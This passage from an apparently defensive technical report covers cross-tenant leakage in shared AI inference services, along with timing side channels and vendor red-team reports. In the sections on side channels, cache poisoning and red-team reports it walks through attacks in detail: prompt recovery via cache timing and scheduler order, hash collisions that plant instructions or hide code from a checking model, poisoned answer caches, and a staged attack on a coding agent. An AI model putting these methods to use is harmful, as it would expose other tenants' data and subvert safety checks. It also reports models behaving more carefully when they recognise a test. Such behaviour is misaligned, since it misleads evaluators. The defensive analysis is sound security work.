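With 500 servers, a tester has a 63% chance of reaching a particular server in 500 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,500. Even then, the tester might not receive the same part of the disk, or another customer might already have overwritten it. A failed search by an outsider is therefore weak evidence that the disks are clean.

Sandboxes can also affect one another through services they share. In September 2026 the security company Check Point described a channel between ChatGPT sandboxes through a shared package server. A package server supplies software libraries, and a provider may let sandboxes reach one even when it has cut them off from the internet. If one sandbox can change something on the server that another can see, the two can communicate.

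A channel between sandboxes exposes a customer's files only if a program in that customer's sandbox sends them. An attacker could use prompt injection to make this happen, for example by hiding instructions in a spreadsheet that tell the model to run code that copies the user's other files to the shared server. A provider can prevent this by giving each tenant a separate package server, or by ensuring that nothing one sandbox does changes what others see. The second option requires care, because even a server that accepts no uploads may keep a visible record of which packages people have requested.

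Customers who upload their own models create a further risk, since some model files can contain commands. In April 2024, researchers at Wiz demonstrated such an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts and runs models for others. The model files used pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens the file. Weak settings in Kubernetes, the software that managed the containers, then let the researchers reach other customers' private models and datasets. tianpan.co's *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the attack.

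According to tianpan.co, the attack did not require bypassing a login, because the weaknesses lay between layers that each looked secure. The Railway break-in likewise combined an isolation flaw with a credential that gave too much access. A tester who examines the container and the credential separately could pass both, so the test needs to start from a container that an attacker already controls and check how far the attacker could get.

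Many model providers rent their processors, so they also depend on how well another company isolates its customers. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published tests of 25 AI computing clouds that rent out processors. It chose not to name the clouds it found vulnerable. This makes it harder for attackers to pick a target, but buyers cannot use the results to rule a cloud in or out. A buyer can ask its model provider which clouds it uses, and ask each cloud whether SemiAnalysis tested it, what the tests found and what it has fixed since.

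### Document stores and saved answers

In September 2026, a cross-tenant flaw also became public in Rovo, the AI assistant from the software company Atlassian. Assistants that search a company's documents can leak data even if the inference engine works perfectly, because a faulty search puts the wrong text into a valid prompt.

Many of these services store documents in a vector index. They convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, convert the question in the same way, and look for the passages with the closest numbers. If all tenants share an index, every search needs a filter. For a question $q$ from tenant $t$, the service should return

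$$\text{the } k \text{ passages } d \text{ with the highest } s(q,d), \text{ where } \text{owner}(d) = t,$$

where $s$ measures similarity. Without the condition on the owner, the search still works and returns the closest passages from anyone's files. A programmer may remember the filter on the main search page but forget it in an export function, a nightly summary or a new tool for agents.

The mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. If a hospital and a shipping company share an index, the hospital's questions about patients will mostly find the hospital's own documents, with or without the filter. The leak appears when someone asks about a subject that another tenant's documents cover and their own do not. Two law firms with similar contracts would see it much sooner. A good way to test for the leak is to upload a document on an unusual subject to only one of two accounts, then ask about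 that subject from the other.

Programmers can reduce the risk by having the database apply the filter to every search, so that individual functions cannot leave it out. If a search arrives without a tenant, the database should return nothing. Some programs apply the filter only when they have a tenant, so a search without one can reach every customer's data. A separate index for each tenant gives stronger protection but costs more to run, and the service can still open the wrong one.

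The search tool should take the tenant's identity from the login. If the model supplies it instead, an attacker can use prompt injection to make the model enter a different one. The same precautions apply to agent memory. Fine-tuning needs stricter separation, because once a shared model has been trained on one tenant's text, no search filter can remove that text from the model.

Some services also save complete answers and return them when a later question is similar enough, which engineers often call semantic caching. This is riskier than prefix caching because it delivers the old answer itself, and the two questions need not be identical. If employees at two companies ask "How much notice do I have to give?", the second employee may receive the first company's policy. An attacker could also ask questions designed to leave a harmful answer in the cache for others. The label on each saved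 answer should therefore include the tenant and, where employees have access to different documents, the user's permissions.

### A table for reviewers

The table lists these faults with a control and a test for each. A reviewer can ask the provider which components it shares between tenants and when it last ran the tests for them. The provider can usually run these tests better than the reviewer can, because it can put two test accounts on the same machine and look directly at memory, disks and logs.

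| Shared component | Typical fault | Visible symptom | Control that prevents it | Test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | The engine passes on a prompt that is too long, and decode reads old pages | A fluent answer that has nothing to do with the prompt, with a success code | Reject the prompt before any transfer; check that prefill has filled every page | Send prompts just above the pool size and near the full context window, and ask for invented facts they contain |
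| Cache transfer between servers | Data from a cancelled request arrives in pages that now belong to someone else | Occasional nonsense or unfamiliar text, mostly at busy times | Keep the pages out of use until the sender has stopped | Cancel many requests during transfer while another account asks questions with known answers |
| Database connections | The reply to a cancelled request goes to the next user | Another user's chat titles or account details | Discard the connection after a cancellation; check who owns the data returned | Cancel requests before the reply arrives and check the owner of the next reply |
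| Container disks | The provider reuses disk space without wiping it | Old data in space that should be empty | Wipe before reuse, or use a separate encryption key for each disk | Write a canary, delete the container and search the disk from another account on the same server |
| Package server for sandboxes | One sandbox can change something that another can see | Often none for the user; odd requests in the server's logs | A separate server for each tenant, or one that sandboxes cannot alter | Try to pass a canary from one sandbox to another |
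| Machines that load customers' models | A model file runs commands and finds a credential that opens other tenants' data | Unexpected programs or use of credentials | File formats that cannot run commands; credentials limited to one tenant | Start from a container under the tester's control and try to reach a second test tenant |
| Document index or agent memory | A search runs without the tenant filter | An answer based on a document the customer does not own | Have the database apply the filter, and return nothing if the tenant is missing | Ask about a subject that only another test tenant's documents cover, through every function that searches |
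| Saved answers | The label leaves out the tenant or the user's permissions | An unusually fast answer with another company's details | Include both in the label | Ask the same question from two accounts that should get different answers |

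## Judging what response times and shared caches reveal

A shared prefix cache can leak information even when every part of the service works as designed. The first token arrives sooner when the beginning of a prompt is already cached. A tenant who guesses a beginning and gets an unusually fast answer therefore learns that someone on the same cache recently sent a prompt that starts the same way. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel because it reveals data that the system never outputs.

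*Governing the KV Cache* reports timings for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Nvidia A100. Given a prompt with a 2,119-token beginning, the model took 149.6 milliseconds to produce its first token when the cache was empty, and 32.8 milliseconds when the beginning was already cached. The difference is 117 milliseconds, or about 0.055 milliseconds per token. An attacker on the internet could often detect the whole difference in one request, but a single-token match would be much harder to detect because ordinary network delays vary by far more than 0.055 milliseconds.

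### Confirming a known text and recovering an unknown one

An attacker who already has a document can check whether someone else has sent it by submitting it once and timing the answer, which comes back faster if the document is cached. This can be damaging even though it reveals no new text. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a law firm whose choice of documents reveals a merger it is working on. A fast answer does not identify the sender, so the attacker needs some other reason to connect the document with the firm.

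When prompts follow a template, an attacker can confirm a guess about what another user sent without having the complete document. Suppose a bank's assistant turns every enquiry into "Show transactions for account" followed by the account number. An attacker who knows the template can test an account number with one request. A cache hit shows that someone asked about that account, but not what the transactions were.

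Recovering text the attacker doesn't know is much harder. By default, vLLM compares prompts in blocks of 16 tokens, and a block matches only if all 16 are right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are

$$152{,}000^{16} \approx 10^{83}$$

possible blocks. If the only unknown is an eight-digit account number, 100 million possibilities remain. An engine that matches single tokens makes recovery far easier, because the attacker can find the first token before guessing the second. Sixteen tokens then take at most about 2.4 million guesses, and far fewer if a language model suggests likely words.

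The match must also start at the first token, so an attacker who doesn't know a name or date at the top of a prompt can't test guesses about the text below it. Noise in the response times causes further errors, and the attacker can't average it out by repeating a guess. The first attempt puts the guess into the cache, so the second is fast whether or not anyone else sent that text. To get another clean measurement, the attacker has to clear the cache and wait for the victim to send the text again.

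### Two laboratory attacks

*I Know What You Asked*, presented by Wu, Zhang and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes PROMPTPEEK, an attack that does not need precise timing. It exploits SGLang's scheduler, which serves waiting requests with longer cache matches first. Suppose a victim has sent "Write to Dr Singh about my results", each name is one token, and the attacker has already recovered "Write to Dr".

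1. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggests likely next words, such as "Smith", "Lee" and "Singh".
2. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests ending in an unlikely token, such as "Write to Dr %", then one request for each suggested name, then more dummies.
3. The first dummies keep the engine busy and put their own text in the cache. The dummies still waiting now match the cache up to and including "%". "Write to Dr Singh" has an equally long match, thanks to the victim's prompt, while the wrong names match one token fewer.
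4. The scheduler leaves "Singh" in its place between the dummies and moves the wrong names to the end. The attacker sees this from the order of the answers.

The researchers tested the attack on Llama 2 13B, running on one A100. In one case, they knew a template for calculating body mass index and recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests, not counting dummy requests. The server could run 16 requests at once, and the method needs more than 16 dummy requests on each side of the guesses. In the cost tests, they tried one guess at a time, so 60 guesses would need at least 2,040 dummy requests.

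The example was also easy. Recovering the details in fill-in-the-blank templates took 3,115 guesses on average. When the attacker did not know the template, PROMPTPEEK recovered 56 of 180 such prompts completely and 102 partly, and failed on 22. Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% for whole prompts across three datasets, but they count partial recoveries as successes. Rare words took especially many guesses. The token "Frank" in "Frankish Kingdom" took 4,093 without background knowledge and 24 with it.

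Song and colleagues measured response time instead of order. They tried to recover a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, from a local SGLang server running a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The attacker first used the chatbot normally, which put the system prompt into the cache, and then sent guesses straight to the engine. Fifteen unrelated requests cleared the cache in about five seconds, so the attacker could reload the system prompt by using the chatbot again and repeat the measurement as often as necessary. This would not be possible with a message that another user sent only once.

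A single measurement detected 88% of cache hits and wrongly classified 10% of misses as hits. Ten measurements detected 99% of hits and misclassified 0.3% of misses. Each guess then took 20 requests, ten with the guessed token and ten with a token known to be wrong. Recovering a token took 5.57 guesses on average, or about 111 requests.

The attack recovered individual tokens with 89% accuracy, but recovering a long prompt requires many successes in a row. If each token had an independent 89% chance, an attacker would recover 50 in a row about three times in a thousand attempts. In the experiment, the most successful 100 of 200 attempts recovered 11.6 tokens on average, and the best attempt recovered 81. The recovered tokens are mostly the opening words of a prompt, which may be its least secret part.

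### Whether the attacks work on production services

Both recovery attacks ran on the researchers' own machines. In a public cloud, the attacker's request must also reach a machine that holds the victim's cache, and PROMPTPEEK's developers left that problem for later work. Song and colleagues argue that reaching the right machine may be easier than it sounds, because services try to send similar prompts to the same machine. OpenAI, for example, routes requests by a hash of their opening tokens.

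Heavy traffic makes the attacks harder. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the time difference grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, but shrank on faster processors. At high request rates it disappeared, because requests spent most of their time waiting. PROMPTPEEK recovered less text with more than 200 simulated users, because new requests pushed the victim's prompt out of the cache. At 200 users, each sending 40 requests every three hours, the total was about 0.74 requests per second. A commercial machine may be much busier, but a provider that copies its cache to outside storage gives an attacker more time.

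Matching cached text in larger units also makes it harder to recover. When Song and colleagues simulated a cache that shared text only in units of four tokens, the share of tokens recovered fell from 91.5% to 49.0%. Larger units do little to stop someone from checking whether a known document is in the cache, because that person already has all the tokens.

Confirmation has also worked through a commercial service. Song's team built a document summariser on DeepSeek's public interface and played both victim and attacker. With documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, they recognised 89% of the ones the victim had uploaded and wrongly flagged 5% of the ones the victim hadn't. Both users' requests went through one DeepSeek account, so the test shows that users of the same application can spy on each other but doesn't show whether separate DeepSeek customers can.

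Even at these error rates, most of an attacker's hits could be false. Suppose the attacker checks 1,000 documents, of which the victim has uploaded ten. The test would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 50 others, so only about 15% of the hits would be real. To recheck them, the attacker would have to wait for the cached copies to expire.

In August 2024 the same team timed 11 commercial services and found that seven answered repeated prompts faster. The faster answers show that those services cached prompts, but the team doesn't describe any test between separate accounts. Gu and colleagues, CacheProbe and KeyPooling audited production services more directly.

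Much of the disagreement stems from differences in who shares a cache. OpenAI and Anthropic keep each customer organisation's cache separate, and Pennas and colleagues list similar boundaries around each subscription on Azure OpenAI and each project on Google's Vertex AI. If these boundaries work, an unrelated customer cannot run the attacks. vLLM, by contrast, shares its cache among all users of an installation unless the operator changes the settings.

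These boundaries alone do not protect clients of the same software company, or users of a gateway with shared credentials, from one another. They need to ask the software company or gateway operator how it separates them.

### Poisoning a cache

An attacker may also be able to change what other users receive. Engines look up cached blocks by their hashes rather than by comparing the text. If two different blocks have the same hash, the engine loads the wrong keys and values, and the model behaves as if it had read the other block. Wu, Ying and colleagues exploited this lookup method in *Cache Me, Catch You* (NDSS 2026).

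The researchers tested vLLM 0.6.4, which used Python's built-in hash function. That function is fast but not designed to resist attack. Finding two blocks with the same hash took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost about $0.05. The researchers copied the structure of the published system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok and ran it with a small Qwen model on their own server. One 16-token block of the prompt contained the date. They wrote a 12-token instruction that replaced the name of a software package with another, and added four tokens to make its hash match that of the date block. Later requests with the genuine date block loaded the malicious instruction.

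The attacker's block has to enter the cache before the genuine one, because a genuine block stays there while people are using it. The date changes daily, which gives the attacker a new opportunity just before the first genuine request with the new date. The team did not attack Grok itself or any other closed service, whose hash functions are unknown.

The same weakness can hide text from a model that checks for dangerous content. In another test, a block of malicious code had the same hash as an earlier, harmless block in the prompt, so the model reviewed the harmless block twice and missed the malicious one. vLLM's handling of images had a simpler flaw, because it hashed the pixels but not the image's dimensions. The researchers changed the dimensions of a dog photograph, which made it unrecognisable but left the pixel data the same. A moderation system approved the altered image, then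 applied the cached result to the original photograph.

Caches that reuse answers to similar questions are easier to attack, since the wording need not match. Researchers tested GPTCache, an open-source cache of this type, with 100 questions from customers who wanted to cancel a subscription. They filled the cache with similar questions whose answers promoted a competitor. On average, 66% of the customers' questions retrieved a poisoned answer, and preparing 500 malicious questions cost $0.75. When the service added retrieved documents to each question, 100 malicious questions achieved a similar result, because the documents made different questions look more alike.

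These caches also reveal more through timing, because a saved answer arrives in milliseconds while a new one can take seconds. Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell that a user had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. One probe detected 81.4% of such questions, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4%. However, the five probes gave a false alarm 15.2% of the time when the user had asked about the same person with a different illness.

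vLLM responded to the poisoning research by adding a random starting value to its hashes as an option, and later an option to use SHA-256, a hash function designed to resist deliberate collisions. Wu and colleagues put the extra cost of SHA-256 at 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or at most 0.4 milliseconds for a 2,000-token prompt. An operator therefore has little reason to keep the weaker function. vLLM also now includes an image's dimensions in its hash. GPTCache added an optional check by a language model, which cut the average rate of poisoned answers from 66% to 27%. More than a quarter of the questions still retrieved a bad answer, and the check added between 0.2 and 3 seconds.

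### Defences and their costs

A separate cache for each tenant removes the signal between tenants, because nobody's guess can match another tenant's text. The provider can get the same result on one physical cache by adding a salt, an extra value that differs for each tenant, to the hash. *Governing the KV Cache* derives the salt from the customer's login:

$$\sigma_c = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(c), \qquad h_0 = H(\sigma_c \,\|\, \text{first } B \text{ tokens}).$$

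Here $c$ is the customer's authenticated identity, $K$ is a secret known only to the server, HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Because each hash depends on the one before it, the salt keeps the cache entries for the whole prompt separate. vLLM accepts a salt with each request but does not require one. Deriving the salt from the login matters because, if users can choose their own, anyone who learns another tenant's salt can join that tenant's cache.

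Neither a separate cache nor a salt protects users from each other if they share one identity. Salting also doesn't work for caches that match similar questions, because it doesn't change how similar two questions are. These caches need a separate index for each tenant.

A provider could keep sharing the public beginning of a prompt and add the salt only where private text starts. This saves more computing, but someone has to decide correctly where the public part ends. *Governing the KV Cache* tests its defence only in simulation.

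CacheSolidarity lets tenants share cached text until the cache shows signs of an attack. It records who created each block and marks the point where a second user reuses one. After that, other users can't reuse someone else's text beyond the marked point. This stops an attacker from recovering a prompt through repeated guesses, but it still allows the first match. One match may be enough for a tenant who wants to know whether a rival has uploaded a particular contract. Pennas and colleagues estimate that 3–4% of prompts containing secrets remain unprotected, based on how often a language model guesses a missing detail at the first attempt. Someone checking for a document they already have doesn't have to guess, so they would succeed more often.

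CacheSolidarity can also switch itself off when response times no longer show whether a request hit the cache. Operators would have to be careful with this option on an engine such as SGLang, where the order of answers could still reveal a match.

Other systems try to share only harmless text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeKV, which keeps every new block private until a series of checks finds nothing sensitive in it. Pennas's team rebuilt SafeKV from its description and found that their version missed sentences such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which imply something private without naming it. Because they were comparing a competitor with their own system and did not have the original code, their result is only a rough guide to SafeKV's accuracy.

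*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes tokens that a detector marks as sensitive from a prompt and shares the stretches of text between them, even if these appear at a different position in the next prompt. In tests, an attacker could not directly recover any marked token, but a language model could work out 2.2% of them exactly from the surrounding text. Any sensitive token the detector missed could be recovered directly. Such detectors look mainly for names, account numbers and similar details, so they might mark nothing in a merger agreement, even though the fact that someone uploaded it could be the secret.

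Adding delay is the least attractive defence. To hide a cache hit completely, the provider must make it take as long as a miss, which removes the customer's speed gain. A random delay may not be enough. If it varies evenly between 0 and 500 milliseconds, averaging 25 measurements reduces the random error to about 29 milliseconds, which makes a difference of 117 milliseconds easy to see. An attacker can collect those measurements when the victim's text keeps returning to the cache, as a system prompt does. Delay is also useless if the service reports how many tokens came from the cache.

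The table gives the costs and gains. The tests used different models, prompts and comparisons, so the numbers do not rank the defences.

| Defence | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A cache per user, tested by Chu and colleagues | Sharing everything | First token 2.3–8.9% later with a 13-billion-parameter model and 8.3–38.9% later with a 70-billion-parameter one |
| A salt after a 2,000-token public beginning, from *Governing the KV Cache* | Sharing everything | Keeps about 93% of the time saved (an estimate) |
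| CacheSolidarity, tested by Pennas and colleagues | A cache per user | Up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency |
| SafeKV, tested by Chu and colleagues | A cache per user | Up to 40.58% less of the extra delay that isolation causes, and up to 2.66 times the throughput |
| CachePrune, tested by Wu and colleagues | No reuse between requests at all | First token up to 4.5 times sooner |
| Delaying every hit to match a miss | Normal caching | No speed gain left for the customer |

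CachePrune's gain would be smaller compared with a separate cache for each customer, which already lets customers reuse their own text. Its test prompts were also near-copies of each other with the sensitive details changed, so they shared more text than prompts usually do.

For most business services, a cache per tenant with a salt tied to the login is the better choice. Companies usually begin their prompts with their own instructions, so they gain little from sharing a cache with other customers. Selective sharing makes more sense for a public chatbot whose users all send the same long instructions or documents. A provider that shares selectively should be able to tell a buyer which text it treats as public, who decides this, and how it tests for private text that the detector misses.

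## What a vendor's red-team report should contain

A vendor's main evidence that its service withstands attack is usually a red-team evaluation, a test in which people or programs attack a system under stated conditions to find how it fails. Model companies publish many of their red-team results in system cards, the long documents released with new models. System cards can tell a buyer a good deal about the model, but much less about faults that expose one customer's data to another, because those faults lie in the engines, disks and databases around the model.

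### Model, application and infrastructure

Vendors use "red-teaming" for tests of the model, the application built on it and the infrastructure underneath. A good result on one does not replace testing the others.

In a model test, the testers look at how the model responds to text by trying to get harmful answers out of it or by trying prompt injection. An injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is hidden in something the model reads, such as an email.

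An application test covers the tools, permissions and connected accounts that a product gives the model. The same model can be more vulnerable in one application than in another. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

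An infrastructure test checks whether one test account can reach another's data. The model's judgement hardly matters here, since GLM-5.3 would have leaked Cloudflare customers' text even if it had resisted every harmful request and hidden instruction. But even perfect isolation between accounts would not have stopped the recruiter's model from approving the candidate with the doctored CV.

The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, also treats the model, its implementation and the infrastructure as separate things to test.

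The three results often have to come from different companies. Anthropic can test Claude, but a customer who uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock depends on Amazon's machines and so needs the infrastructure results from Amazon. If a software company connects Claude to its clients' mailboxes, only that company can test the finished application.

### Ten things to look for

A vendor should cover the following points separately for each kind of test.

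1. The exact system and version, including which safeguards were on. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives that figure for the share of OpenAI's indirect attacks that the model resisted. GPT-6 Astra, from the same family, resisted 99.79%, so Sol failed about 14 times as often. Safeguards can make an even larger difference. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without them and 0.5% with them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, states plainly that the cyber safeguards were off and that the results do not describe public deployment.

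2. The threat model, meaning who the attacker is, what access they start with and what they want. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* puts the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol at about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. A vendor that tested only what users type would have missed most of the problem. For a shared service, the attackers must include another paying tenant.

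3. The testers' access and independence. The reader needs to know who paid them, who chose the tests and what they could see. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by an organisation that studies biological risks, explains that OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model but SecureBio kept control of the method. Testers of isolation also need access to the provider's machines and logs. A tester can itself be a shared dependency, since Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, describes test incidents at the three companies that reportedly involved one outside firm.

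4. The time and money spent. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November. A reader can judge from this how hard the testers were able to look. For automated attacks, the vendor should give the number of requests and the computing cost.

5. Whether the attackers adapted to the defences. If they only replay a list of old attacks, a good result may show little more than that the vendor has dealt with that list. OpenAI has retired two of its earlier prompt-injection tests because recent models had become too good at them for the scores to be informative.

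6. The number of attempts and of different scenarios. Ten runs of one attack are weaker evidence than one run of each of ten attacks.

7. Success rates, with their uncertainty and what they count. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance on each try, and testers try it ten times in each of 50 scenarios. The vendor could report a success rate of 10% per attempt or about 65% per scenario, and both would be correct.

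8. Severity rules that the testers wrote before they began. An average can hide the most serious failures. In difficult simulated office tasks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records unintended outcomes in 3.4% of cases, and in 3.0% once the model had rules on when to ask the user for approval. The rate for leaking data went from 4.3% to 4.5%. On a shared service, one answer containing another tenant's contract should count as a critical failure, however many harmless answers surround it.

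9. The failures that testers found, and what happened when they tried again after the fix. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests in one of SecureBio's tests. OpenAI supplied a new variant, which refused all of them. Had SecureBio published only the second result, readers would not have known that the model's own defence had failed. Flaws that customers need to hear about individually belong in a vulnerability disclosure.

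10. What the testers left out. If nobody attacked the agent's memory or the export function, the vendor should say so, because readers may take silence for a pass.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make $n$ independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance $p$ of success, and none succeeds. The probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce one 5% of the time is

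$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 300 attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, by what statisticians call the rule of three. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

A rate of 1% is high if the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

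$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A vendor could therefore truthfully report no success in 300 attempts against a service that an attacker would probably break within 100.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result is strong, but weaker than the headline suggests for a browser agent that reads thousands of untrusted pages.

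Repeated runs of the same scenario make the number of attempts look larger than it is. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test of Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In this mode an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's approval. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. Runs of one scenario often end the same way, so the 720 runs were probably worth fewer independent ones. A common correction is

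$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{720}{1 + 9\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the ten runs of a scenario are. If they are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), the rule of three gives a limit of 0.4%. If they always agree ($\rho = 1$), only 72 independent results remain and the limit is about 4%. Halfway between, it is 2.3%. Anyone who reports repeated runs should give the results for each scenario so that readers can make this correction.

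Even the 4% limit applies only to attacks like the 72 in the test. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this particular agent, and it worked roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample. He put up a web page that looked like an archive of notebook records and asked for a summary. Then:

1. The server refused the agent's normal request, so the agent tried a command-line tool and received a ZIP file.
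2. The agent unpacked the file and sensibly refused to run the unknown program inside.
3. It wrote a small script of its own to read the records, and ran it in the unpacked folder.
4. That folder held a file with the same name as a standard system component. The script loaded this file instead of the real one, and the attacker's code ran.

The page contained no instructions to do anything harmful, and each of the agent's decisions was defensible. If Rehberger succeeded in, say, seven of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 93%, and even the low end is far above 4%.

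The rule of three assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Adaptive attackers learn from each refusal and change the next attempt, so their chance rises as they go. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in January 2025 that new attacks developed against a particular model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. NIST advised evaluators to keep adapting their attacks and to measure success over repeated attempts.

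The assumption that attempts are independent can also fail in the other direction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's results for up to 100 attempts. The last column shows the results expected if each attempt had the same, independent 4.7% chance of success.

| Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Expected if independent |
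|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks always succeed in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average attack success rate is then 10% after one attempt and still 10% after a hundred. That average should not reassure a buyer whose application resembles the weak scenario, or who faces an attacker free to choose it.

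Many isolation faults appear every time under certain conditions and never otherwise. A thousand short prompts would have missed the fault with GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare, which a single over-long prompt would have triggered. For such faults, the report should therefore list the conditions the vendor tested, such as prompt lengths, cancelled requests and heavy load.

Tests for faults that depend on timing also need many trials. Suppose a tester cancels 10,000 requests while their caches are in transit, and no canary turns up in another account. By the rule of three, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the leak rate is no higher than about 0.03% of cancellations. On a service with a million such cancellations a day, that could still mean up to 300 leaks a day.

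### Grading the published reports

The table grades the September 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on some of these points, with SecureBio's report on the later GPT-6.2 Astra for comparison. The Opus entries come mainly from the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| Point | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during the test | Clear: agent tests ran without the extra production safeguards | Mostly clear: off for jailbreaks, on for Gray Swan's test | Clear: states them for each variant |
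| Outside testers | Yes, including METR and Frontier Design | Yes, including Gray Swan for prompt injection | Independent, with control of its own method |
| Prompt injection | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every test reported | Resisted 99.99% of direct and 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests; 8.5% success within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's | Outside its scope |
| A weakness it admits | Refused malicious agent requests at the lowest rate of the models compared | Leaked data in 4.5% of difficult office tasks | An early variant rarely refused one kind of request |
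| Isolation between tenants | Nothing among the summary's cyber, safeguards and agent-safety findings | No section on it among those on safety, robustness, alignment and monitoring | Outside its scope |

Anthropic's comparison for Opus 5.5 means little without the earlier model's results. In Gray Swan's general test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to the summary, Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. A buyer who plans to give it access to email or files should find out which instructions those are.

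Part of the large gap between OpenAI's two results for indirect attacks on Astra comes from different ways of counting failures. A failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would give about a 3% chance of at least one failure in 15 independent attempts. Gray Swan also used different attacks. OpenAI's own test relies on GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026), so Astra may have become especially good at resisting it. For jailbreaks, OpenAI guarded against this by including attackers that it had kept out of training.

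Gray Swan's 8.5% is the better guide for a buyer, but it has limits too. The 1,810 attacks came from competitions held in the first half of the year, so nobody had designed them to defeat Astra's finished safeguards. Gray Swan is also closer to the vendors than it might appear. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on one of its public competitions (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026), along with staff of the American and British government institutes that test AI. Working together helps the institutes and companies agree on methods, but it also gives the companies under test a say in those methods.

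A buyer would have to confirm that Gray Swan used the same attacks, scenarios and safeguards for Astra and Opus 5 before concluding from their figures of 8.5% and 2.0% that Opus 5 is four times as safe.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November, openly reports some setbacks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that after the model's resistance to jailbreaks slipped, OpenAI changed the conditions under which it refuses requests. The model also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be lower than its rate in ordinary use.

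A buyer can use these cards to compare models and decide how much to trust one with tools, but they are close to useless for assessing tenant isolation. The GPT-6 Astra card includes the words "stricter isolation", but they refer to OpenAI's own development and use of the model. The GPT-6.2 card has a section on security controls, and a buyer should ask OpenAI whether anyone tested those controls with two customer accounts. If a vendor answers a question about isolation with a system card, the buyer should ask again for the infrastructure test.

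### Details that vendors hold back

Vendors have good reasons not to publish everything. A published attack may work against other products, or against customers who have not yet installed the fix. Test prompts lose their value if they end up in a model's training data, because the model may learn to pass the test without becoming safer in general. A detailed map of internal systems helps intruders, as the stolen source code did at Railway.

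A vendor can publish most of the ten points, including the version, the dates, the number of attempts, the success rates and the list of untested parts, without helping anyone repeat an attack. It can give customers more detail under a confidentiality agreement, as vendors commonly do with the penetration-test letters in their audit packs.

Confidentiality works less well for a service with thousands of customers, because one of them may be the attacker. Sending every tenant instructions for reaching another tenant's cache would be close to publishing them. The vendor should withhold the working steps of an unfixed attack, but it can tell customers which component failed, how serious the failure was and when it expects to retest. If a large buyer needs more, the vendor can let a named reviewer read the full report without taking a copy.

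## What a vulnerability disclosure should contain

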